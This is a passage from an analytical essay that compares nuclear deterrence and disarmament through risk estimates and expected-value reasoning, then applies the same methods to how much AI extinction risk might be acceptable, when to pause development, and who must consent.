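Forecasts also vary too little with the size of the disaster. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an annual chance of about 0.05 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. Superforecasters in the later survey gave about the same annual chance for 10 million deaths. The two groups were partly different people and answered in different years, but every war that kills 800 million people also kills at least 10 million, so the smaller disaster should be noticeably more likely.

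The next table puts the main estimates on the same scale. It includes a forecast from *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a project that asked forecasters for the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022. The last column assumes that the annual chance never changes.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace's rule, 1949 to 2026 | Nuclear war between nuclear powers | 1.3% | 47% |
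| Hellman | Major nuclear war | about 1% | 39% |
| Fault tree, median | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% | 36% |
| Jeffreys prior, 1949 to 2026 | Nuclear war between nuclear powers | 0.6% | 27% |
| American public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.5% | 23% |
| Forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 16% |
| Experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 12% |
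| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 2% |

Median estimates don't show how much individual experts disagree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The experts estimated the chance of each further step, from another 100 deaths to a nuclear strike on an American state. In one of the China scenarios, their estimates for the nuclear strike spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If the scenario occurred once a second, one participant's figures would imply an all-out war after about eleven seconds, while another's would imply one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

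Some of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance ends up with 1 in 100,000, while 1 per cent for each step gives 1 in 10 billion. The difference between 10 and 1 per cent is still important, and the participants also disagreed about the order of the steps. The organisers had hoped to find out which kinds of crisis were most dangerous, but no difference between the scenarios came close to statistical significance. Participants' fields of expertise were unrelated to their estimates.

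### The level of risk and the effect of a policy

All of these figures describe a world in which states practise deterrence. To compare deterrence with disarmament, a government has to know how the risks would change if it disarmed.

Suppose that deterrence carries a 1 per cent annual chance of two-sided war in each of two hypothetical worlds. A disarmed United States would face a 2 per cent annual chance of a one-sided attack in the first world and a 30 per cent chance in the second. With Lackey's factor of fifteen, disarmament has fewer expected deaths over a year in the first world, and deterrence has fewer in the second. As long as neither superpower disarms, both worlds can have exactly the same history, including the same crises and false alarms, so another century of peace under deterrence would not show which world we live in.

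The risk of war can decide between the policies by itself if it exceeds Lackey's limit of one in fifteen, or about 0.14 per cent a year over 50 years. Every estimate in the table except the superforecasters' exceeds that limit. A reader who trusted both the factor and the estimates could therefore favour disarmament without considering how likely an attack on a disarmed country would be.

But the factor could be as low as two, or close to one if either kind of war caused a nuclear winter. Most of the estimates also cover the whole world, so they include wars that American disarmament would not prevent, such as one between India and Pakistan. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed spread the risk roughly evenly over five conflicts, three of which involve the United States directly. On that basis, about 3 percentage points of their 5 per cent come from wars that American disarmament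 might prevent. With a factor of fifteen, deterrence would then lead to fewer expected deaths than disarmament if disarming created more than a 45 per cent chance of a one-sided attack by 2045.

If the superforecasters are right, no policy can reduce the chance of a catastrophe before 2045 by more than 1 percentage point. Even a reduction that small could matter a great deal to someone who thinks war is vastly worse than domination.

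#### Estimates that do compare policies

Barrett and colleagues used their fault tree to test two changes. In their model, the median risk of war by mistake fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year when both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gave leaders more time to check an alarm. It fell to 0.5 per cent when both countries lowered their alert level half the time. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that a country at lowered alert would never launch on a false alarm. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published a summary of the study, cautions that analysts need to examine how either change would affect other risks, including intentional war, before recommending it.

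That caution applies even more to disarmament. If the United States had no nuclear weapons, it could not launch any by mistake, and Russian leaders would have no American missiles to fear. The fault tree would show nearly all the risk disappearing, but it leaves out a deliberate attack on a disarmed country, which is what defenders of deterrence worry about.

Williams and colleagues asked participants directly how much various policies would reduce the risk. The median expert thought that a secure communications network for crises would cut it by 25 per cent, and that six policies together would halve it. The survey covered 23 policies, but not unilateral disarmament. Participants also said whether they thought total disarmament was a good aim, but their answers don't show what they thought would happen if one country disarmed.

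In the Carnegie Endowment workshops, participants who disagreed widely about the level of risk agreed more about which steps towards war mattered most. The largest gains came from stopping escalation after someone had used a nuclear weapon, partly because of how the organisers measured gains. When the organisers asked for practical ways to prevent the most important steps, participants often struggled to name any.

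Statisticians have tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons on war by comparing pairs of countries that both have them with pairs in which neither does. In one such study, reviewed by Steward, Rauchhaus found with 95 per cent confidence that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both had them. Steward finds this unconvincing because the data included many pairs with no reason to fight, and because the method fails when one group has had no wars.

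Bell and Miller corrected for the second problem and found that the estimate was much less precise than it had appeared. If the Kargil conflict doesn't count as a war, pairs of countries without nuclear weapons are about 1.6 times as likely to fight as pairs in which both have them, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 30. If Kargil does count, they are about half as likely to fight, with a range from 0.08 to 3. Whether it counts depends on a difference of about 100 battlefield deaths. Even a precise estimate would be of limited use here, because these studies count all wars, not just nuclear ones, and compare two nuclear-armed countries with two unarmed ones, whereas unilateral disarmament leaves one country armed.

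### What past disarmament can show

The end of the Cold War is the largest change in nuclear danger so far. Scouras judges that a nuclear war with Russia became less likely and less destructive, though by 2021 he thought Russia was again a threat to take very seriously. The superpowers cut their arsenals at about the time they stopped treating each other as enemies, so nobody can say how much of the drop in risk came from the cuts. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, notes that some analysts still warned of a war by mistake after the arsenals had shrunk. Both superpowers also kept enough weapons to destroy the other, so the period shows how much political relations matter under deterrence but gives no example of a superpower without a nuclear deterrent.

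South Africa is the clearest case of a country that gave up nuclear weapons it had built itself. It made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Nobody attacked it or tried to dominate it afterwards, so disarmament does not always end in disaster. But South Africa had no nuclear-armed rival on its borders, and Cuban troops were already leaving nearby Angola. It disarmed partly because it had become safer. Governments that feel threatened tend to keep their weapons, so the experience of countries that disarmed is a poor guide to what would happen if the others did too.

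Ukraine, by contrast, looks like evidence for deterrence. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine sent them to Russia by 1996, after Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A defender of deterrence can reasonably argue that Russia would have hesitated to invade a nuclear power.

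Ukraine had never had a working deterrent, however, because Moscow kept control of the launch codes. To get one, Ukraine would have had to take over the weapons and maintain them against the wishes of both Russia and the United States, and Russia might have used force to stop it. The invasion was also conventional, so it is better evidence for the risk of domination after disarmament than for the risk of the one-sided nuclear attack in Lackey's comparison.

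The war in Ukraine produced one estimate of the risk to a country without nuclear weapons. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence in the autumn of 2022 put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew before that happened, so the estimate was never tested.

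The war in Ukraine is also ambiguous evidence about whether nuclear deterrence works. Putin put Russian nuclear forces on alert in February 2022, and some people count this threat as a success because NATO sent no troops. Weiner counts it as a failure because the United States and its allies still sent Ukraine increasingly sophisticated weapons.

Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet weapons, and no nuclear power has invaded either of them. That makes four countries, one of which was later invaded by a nuclear power. Laplace's rule would put the chance of such an invasion for the next country that gives up its weapons at 2/6, or one in three. But none of the four was a superpower facing another superpower, so we can infer almost nothing from this figure about the United States in the 1980s.

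New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. If the risk of war now rises, the loss of those limits could be the cause, or bad relations between the two countries could have both raised the risk and made a new treaty difficult. Williams and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling participants to consider only what a treaty would do, and to ignore what signing one would reveal about relations between the countries.

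Waiting won't quickly show which of these explanations is right. If the end of the treaty doubled the annual risk of war from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of twenty years without a war would be 67 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if the risk had stayed the same. It would take almost 300 years without a war for the evidence to favour the lower risk by twenty to one.

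## Expected-value arguments for and against accepting AI extinction risk

Economists and philosophers now use the same method to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. They mostly consider superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. It might cure most diseases and make everyone rich, or it might kill everyone if its goals conflicted with ours. Nobody has measured the chance of extinction, so they usually calculate how high it could be before building the technology was no longer worth the risk. Their answers range from less than 1 per cent to any risk short of certain extinction, depending on their assumptions.

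### The acceptance threshold

Suppose that life without advanced AI is worth V, that success would add G, and that extinction is worth nothing. If p is the chance that building AI causes extinction, then building it has an expected value of (1 − p)(V + G), and never building it has a value of V. Building is better when

p < G / (V + G).

The next table sets V at 1.

| What success adds (G) | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
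| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 34 | 97% |

This is a break-even point like those in the nuclear comparisons, so someone still has to judge whether the true risk is above or below it. G is an average over every outcome in which people survive. If G would be 0.5 with AI delivering the benefits in all of those outcomes, but it delivered them in only half, G would be 0.25 and the threshold would fall from 33 to 20 per cent.

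### Why more wealth adds so little

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, with a later version in 2024), the Stanford economist Jones considers whether to accept a risk of extinction from an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. His answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, or utility. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility has a ceiling.

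Jones sets the scale of utility by assuming that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of about $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, the utility of a year at consumption c is 7 − 1/c. A year at today's standard of living scores 6, ten times the consumption scores 6.9, and infinite consumption scores 7. Jones (2025) puts these diminishing returns more simply in a set of slides, where he says we do not need a fourth flat-screen television.

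The total over all future years, with later years counting for less, is 325 without AI and about 342 with it. G is therefore about 17, and the threshold is 17/342, or 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the threshold to 7.1 per cent.

Longer lives have a much larger effect because this ceiling doesn't apply to extra years. If AI also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the total would rise to 458 and the threshold to 29 per cent. The table gives Jones's thresholds for three values of γ.

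| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Someone who expects AI to bring only wealth should therefore be cautious unless γ is close to 1, while someone who expects it to double lifespans could accept a risk of one in four. Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

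The same paper has a simpler model in which people can run the AI for as long as they like. Each year of use adds 10 per cent to consumption and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, and using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, with a 33 per cent total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent risk.

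If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, it is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and nobody should use the AI. Jones says that both rates are "completely made up". An error of one percentage point in an unmeasured rate can therefore determine whether the AI should be used for 40 years or not at all.

Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Lackey's prisoners had the same reason to be indifferent between the dictator's two lotteries. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower his thresholds.

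### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets much higher thresholds because he assumes much longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously. He considers only what would be best for people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view.

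Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. V is then 40 and G is 1,360, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

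These figures weight every year of life equally, however far in the future it is. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, which is Bostrom's medium rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years now and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The threshold then falls from Bostrom's headline figure of 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, which is still far above most of Jones's figures.

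Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more years they already have. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But he uses a mild value for this effect, taken from health economics. With that value, someone who has 40 years left and doesn't discount future years would accept the coin toss if winning gave them a little over 100 years. In his 2026 reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks most people would reject such trades. He gives no survey evidence, but Bostrom would need such evidence to claim that his model describes what existing people want.

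Bostrom says that, all things considered, he would not endorse a person-affecting view. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view and is worth studying separately. Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part first, when policymakers may act on it before he has studied the rest.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Counting the loss of future generations made nuclear war look vastly worse than domination, and it can similarly make AI extinction look worse by raising V. Carl Sagan and Turco's estimate is a quadrillion people over 10 million years. If each lives for 70 years, V is about 70 quadrillion years of life. If AI gave 1,360 extra years to each of the 8.2 billion people now alive and changed nothing for anyone later, G would be about 11 trillion years. The threshold would fall from 97 per cent to about 0.016 per cent, or roughly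 1 in 6,000.

But success would probably affect later generations too, and that raises G. If it made all later lives 10 per cent better, the threshold would be about 9 per cent. Success might also protect later generations, since Bostrom argues that a superintelligence on our side could help prevent wars and stop new biological weapons. If humanity had, say, a 20 per cent chance of dying out early without AI, and success removed this danger, V would be 80 per cent of the value of a full future, G would be the other 20 per cent, and the threshold would be 20 per cent. So caring about future people doesn't automatically favour caution.

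Jones found both effects in his own model when he lowered the discount rate, which makes the future count for more. He assumed that AI would bring infinite consumption and set γ at 2. With no change in lifespan, the threshold fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. When AI also halved the death rate, the threshold rose from about 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too, and with little discounting their extra years add up to a very large total.

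The 91 per cent figure depends on the assumption that, without AI, the death rate stays at 1 per cent a year forever. If ordinary medicine would also halve the death rate after 100 years, Jones's equations give a threshold of about 39 per cent, and if it would take 20 years, about 10 per cent. A person who cares about the distant future should want to know whether AI is the only way to get the cures, since a delay of 20 years matters little over such a long period.

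Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected strongly to leaving out future generations. One pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent risk does allow such gambles, since a 3 per cent chance of success is enough.

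A defender of the person-affecting view replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. He cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is reasonable evidence about what people care about, but weaker evidence about what they ought to care about. The critic objected mainly to using the view to make decisions that affect everyone.

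### Now or later

If the risk is below the threshold, building AI immediately is better than never building it, but waiting might be better still. Suppose V is 1, G is 0.5 and the chance of extinction is 10 per cent today. Building now has an expected value of 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.35, compared with 1 for never building. If a delay would cut the risk to 7 per cent and reduce the value of success by 2 per cent, building later has an expected value of 0.93 × 1.5 × 0.98, or about 1.37. Waiting is therefore better, even though the original risk was less than a third of the threshold.

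A delay that cuts the risk from 10 to 7 per cent is worthwhile if it reduces the value of success by less than 1 − 0.90/0.93, or about 3.2 per cent. V and G matter here only as part of that value. A much larger G makes building AI more attractive than never building it, but also makes it more important that the attempt succeeds.

If the risk is above the threshold now, AI may still be worth building later. With the same V and G, a 40 per cent risk fails the test, since 0.6 × 1.5 is only 0.9. If safety research could reduce the risk to 10 per cent while lowering the value of success by 5 per cent, building later would be worth about 1.28.

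#### What waiting costs people alive today

For existing people, the main cost of delay is that some of them die before the launch. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate m₀ before a successful launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after it, while safety research reduces the risk at a rate r. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

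Above that level, another year of research prevents more expected deaths from AI than the delay adds from ordinary causes. With 40 years of life expectancy, m₀ is 2.5 per cent a year. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and more than nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

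If safety research is very slow, waiting is pointless because people die in the meantime and the risk hardly changes. With no progress at all, launching immediately is best in Bostrom's basic model even at a 95 per cent risk. Very fast research also makes the best wait short, because the launch soon becomes safe. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and research makes slow but steady progress.

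The constant death rate in Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die in the early years of a delay. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the 2.5 per cent in his model. Death rates are low now because many people are young, and they will rise as those people age. At 0.75 per cent, the formula puts the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to 6 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to about 11 years. The actual wait would be somewhat shorter because the death rate would rise during it. In the example above, where delay cuts the risk from 10 to 7 per cent, existing people would gain from waiting up to about 16 months at Bostrom's rate and nearly five years at the lower one.

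#### What waiting costs humanity

If the survival of humanity matters most, ordinary deaths hardly affect when advanced AI should be built. If humanity's future would last 10 million years, a ten-year delay would take up a millionth of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about one in a million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

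Waiting is also risky on this view, since something else might destroy humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the benefit of more safety research. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

The next table compares the two views. In it, research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, starting from 20 per cent. The background risks of extinction are invented.

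| What waiting costs | Launch when the risk from AI reaches | Length of wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% of existing people die each year | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.75% of existing people die each year | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.5% chance a year of extinction from other causes | 4.5% | 14 years |
| 0.1% chance a year of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01% chance a year of extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 51 years |

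The background risk is as hard to measure as the risk of nuclear war. If war has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction if it happens, nuclear weapons add only 0.01 per cent a year to the background risk, as in the last row. But research is unlikely to keep cutting the risk from AI by a tenth every year for half a century. If progress slowed to 2 per cent a year and the background risk was 0.1 per cent, humanity should launch the AI when the risk from it fell to just under 5 per cent.

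#### When to pause, and what could go wrong

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one version of his model, research cuts the risk at 70 per cent a year for the first few months after that point, at 25 per cent for another year, and much more slowly afterwards. The best pause then usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and comes after the system is built but before it is widely used. He therefore recommends moving quickly at first and slowing down near the end.

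This advice depends heavily on those early months. There would be less reason to hurry towards the finished system if researchers learned little from it. The same is true if nobody could be relied on to stop once it existed, because the only time for safety work might be beforehand.

Testing also makes a fixed launch date less sensible. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. But he assumes the people in charge will act on the results.

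Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, research might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, better computers might make progress more sudden when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. In an invented example, a pause has a three in four chance of cutting the risk from 10 to 7 per cent and a one in four chance of raising it to 15. The average risk after the pause is 9 per cent, so the pause is worth at most 1.1 per cent of the value of success, about a third of what a reliable pause would be worth. This is a reason to design pauses carefully, but it doesn't show that launching at 10 per cent is safe. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

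Models of delay are also easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that, because of an error, his code had sometimes failed to find the best option. In the corrected version, a pause is the best option in some cases.

#### Paying to reduce the risk

Governments could also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much reducing the risk would be worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

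In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, well below the medians of 5 or 10 per cent in a survey of AI researchers that he cites. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that a country should spend 15.8 per cent of its output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the country should spend 29.5 per cent.

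A 1 per cent risk is below all of Jones's thresholds in the earlier table, but under his later model, people should spend a sixth of their income to reduce it. A risk can be worth taking if the only alternative is never to build AI, and still be far higher than it should be.

The spending figure is no more certain than the thresholds. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. He told Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right number was (Gilson 2026). Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a government concerned with everyone's welfare might give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a tiny long-run risk of extinction,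 especially if it gave the future a lot of weight and expected AI to bring fast growth.

### Who has to agree

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Launching superintelligence would put everyone's life at risk, including people who would refuse if asked. The patient in the surgery comparison decides whether to have the operation, but a few companies or governments would make the decision about AI for everybody. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks may be too strict, but he wants a solid majority of humanity to agree.

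Bostrom replied to a similar comment online that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's estimate of the odds. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not justify acting on the result.

People with fatal illnesses could also complain that a majority that votes to wait ten years has decided, without their consent, that they will die before the cures arrive. A consequentialist treats these deaths as seriously as deaths caused by AI. Someone with Kenny's outlook might say that launching a dangerous system kills people, whereas waiting only fails to save them. But even if that distinction is accepted, the sick have a great deal to lose from delay. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to people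 who are already badly off would favour an earlier launch.

Future people cannot vote on either choice. Häggström's majority would therefore protect them only if enough living people cared about them.

A majority might also choose a different launch date from the one that maximises total life expectancy, even if everyone voted selfishly. Suppose that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and that the annual chance of dying is 6 per cent for an 80-year-old and 0.2 per cent for a 30-year-old (both invented figures). The 80-year-old would gain by launching once the risk fell to about 36 per cent, while the 30-year-old would wait until it was about 1 per cent. The median age of the world's population is only a little over 30, so most voters would be closer in age to the 30-year-old. The date that maximises total life expectancy would be earlier than many of them wanted, because the old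 have much more to gain from an early launch. The gap narrows if people also want a better life soon. If the 30-year-old discounted the future at 3 per cent a year and expected life after a successful launch to be twice as good, she would accept a risk of about 12 per cent.

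## What the nuclear comparisons show about AI policy choices

A government that thinks advanced AI might kill everyone can let its companies continue at full speed, slow them down on its own, or slow them down under an agreement with its rivals. These options resemble deterrence, unilateral disarmament and mutual disarmament. The worse disaster is now extinction instead of nuclear war. The lesser one is still domination by a rival, which may overtake a country that slows down. To compare the options, a government needs to know how each would change the chances of both disasters, but most published figures give only the overall chance of extinction.

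### Estimates of extinction risk

The research group AI Impacts collected answers for the newest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 per cent. Only one in ten invited researchers replied, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to find participants.

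AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is broader than extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), however, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median answer as a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". If half of that 10 per cent covers futures in which people survive without power, the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, and the other half belongs in a separate column of the decision matrix with its own value.

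Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent among the audience at a Harvard event, who were asked a similar question with the word "unimpeded" added. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable. But he adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

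*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The result matches the median answer of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but this is weak confirmation because the models probably learned from text that discusses the same surveys.

Many people who give these estimates also don't say which policy they assume. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10 per cent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving gives about 50 per cent with no stated period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams specifies a policy, and a government would also need his estimate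 with regulation to compare the two.

#### Estimates under different conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to a comparison. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progress was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Slowing down would not necessarily remove those 8 percentage points of risk, because the slow scenario assumes that AI is still only a capable assistant everywhere in the world in 2030, which no single government can bring about. Progress might also be slow because the technology turned out to be harder than expected.

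For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks and consider the effect of safeguards. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts rated every risk lower with cost-effective safeguards in place. They still gave five of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so the study provides little information about the risk of extinction.

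The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published figures for particular policies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites two from a worked example with three leading companies. In that example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed and falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. With a more optimistic starting point of 25 per cent, the same policy lowers the risk to 10 per cent.

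If the 35-point fall were real, slowing would pass even Kavka's disaster avoidance test unless it raised the chance of domination by more than 35 points. But the figures are judgements chosen to illustrate a scenario. A government would need to know the real figures, which nobody has measured so far.

### A case with three policies

The probabilities in the next table are invented, and all cover the same period. In the last column, certain domination would score 100 and certain extinction would score 500, so lower scores are better.

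| Policy | Extinction | Domination by a rival | Either disaster | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing at speed | 10% | 5% | 15% | 55 |
| Slowing alone | 7% | 12% | 19% | 47 |
| Slowing alone, with less effect on extinction | 9.5% | 12% | 21.5% | 59.5 |
| Slowing by agreement, and the rival complies | 5% | 5% | 10% | 30 |
| Slowing by agreement, and the rival cheats | 9% | 25% | 34% | 70 |

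Kavka's principle favours continuing over slowing alone, because continuing carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster and slowing alone carries 19 per cent. Slowing alone lowers the chance of extinction by 3 points but raises the chance of domination by 7, so expected value favours it if extinction is more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as domination. Few people would think extinction only twice as bad as rule by a rival that might one day lose power, so on these figures Kavka's principle and expected value favour opposite policies for almost everyone.

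If slowing alone reduces the chance of extinction only to 9.5 per cent, the break-even point rises from 2.3 to 14. The chance of extinction without any slowdown is 10 per cent in both versions, so a government could not learn which version it faced from even a perfect survey of that risk.

A person who thinks extinction is 1,000 times as bad as domination will favour slowing AI development in both versions, if slowing reduces the risk of extinction at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes how it might fail to. Part of the danger comes from training a more capable model, and part comes from each month that a capable model is in use. Slowing down spreads the same training over more months, which increases the danger from use and leaves the danger from training unchanged. So it lowers the total risk only if researchers use the extra time to make the models safer.

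Gan tests a rule that reserves minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and for safety research. If the research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under ten other sets of assumptions about how safety research works, similar rules lower it by 15 to 71 points. Gan's starting figures are also judgements, but the reason slowing can backfire does not depend on them.

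#### When the rival slows too

An agreement with the rival to slow AI development changes the comparison much as mutual disarmament did. If the rival complies, the chance of extinction is half what it would be under continuing, and the chance of domination is no higher. Continuing then has no advantage under either Kavka's principle or expected value, however bad extinction is. The agreement still leaves more risk than complete mutual disarmament would, because both countries keep developing AI.

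But the rival might cheat, and a country that discovers this late could be in a worse position than if it had slowed alone and kept watch. Under Kavka's principle, the agreement is better than continuing only if the chance of cheating is below about 21 per cent. If extinction is five times as bad as domination, the agreement is better than continuing if the chance of cheating is below 62.5 per cent, and better than slowing alone if it is below 42.5 per cent. A government that gives more weight to extinction can therefore accept a less reliable agreement.

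Cheating is also dangerous for the cheater. In the table, it raises the rival's chance of dominating by 20 percentage points, but it raises the chance of extinction, which would include the rival, by 4 points. A rival that believed these figures would cheat only if it thought extinction was less than five times as bad as dominating was good. A superpower had more reason to want to be the only one with nuclear weapons than a country has to want to be the only one racing towards an AI that may kill its own people. But leaders who share LeCun's estimate will see no such danger, so they need a different reason to comply.

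### What the positions of 2026 assume

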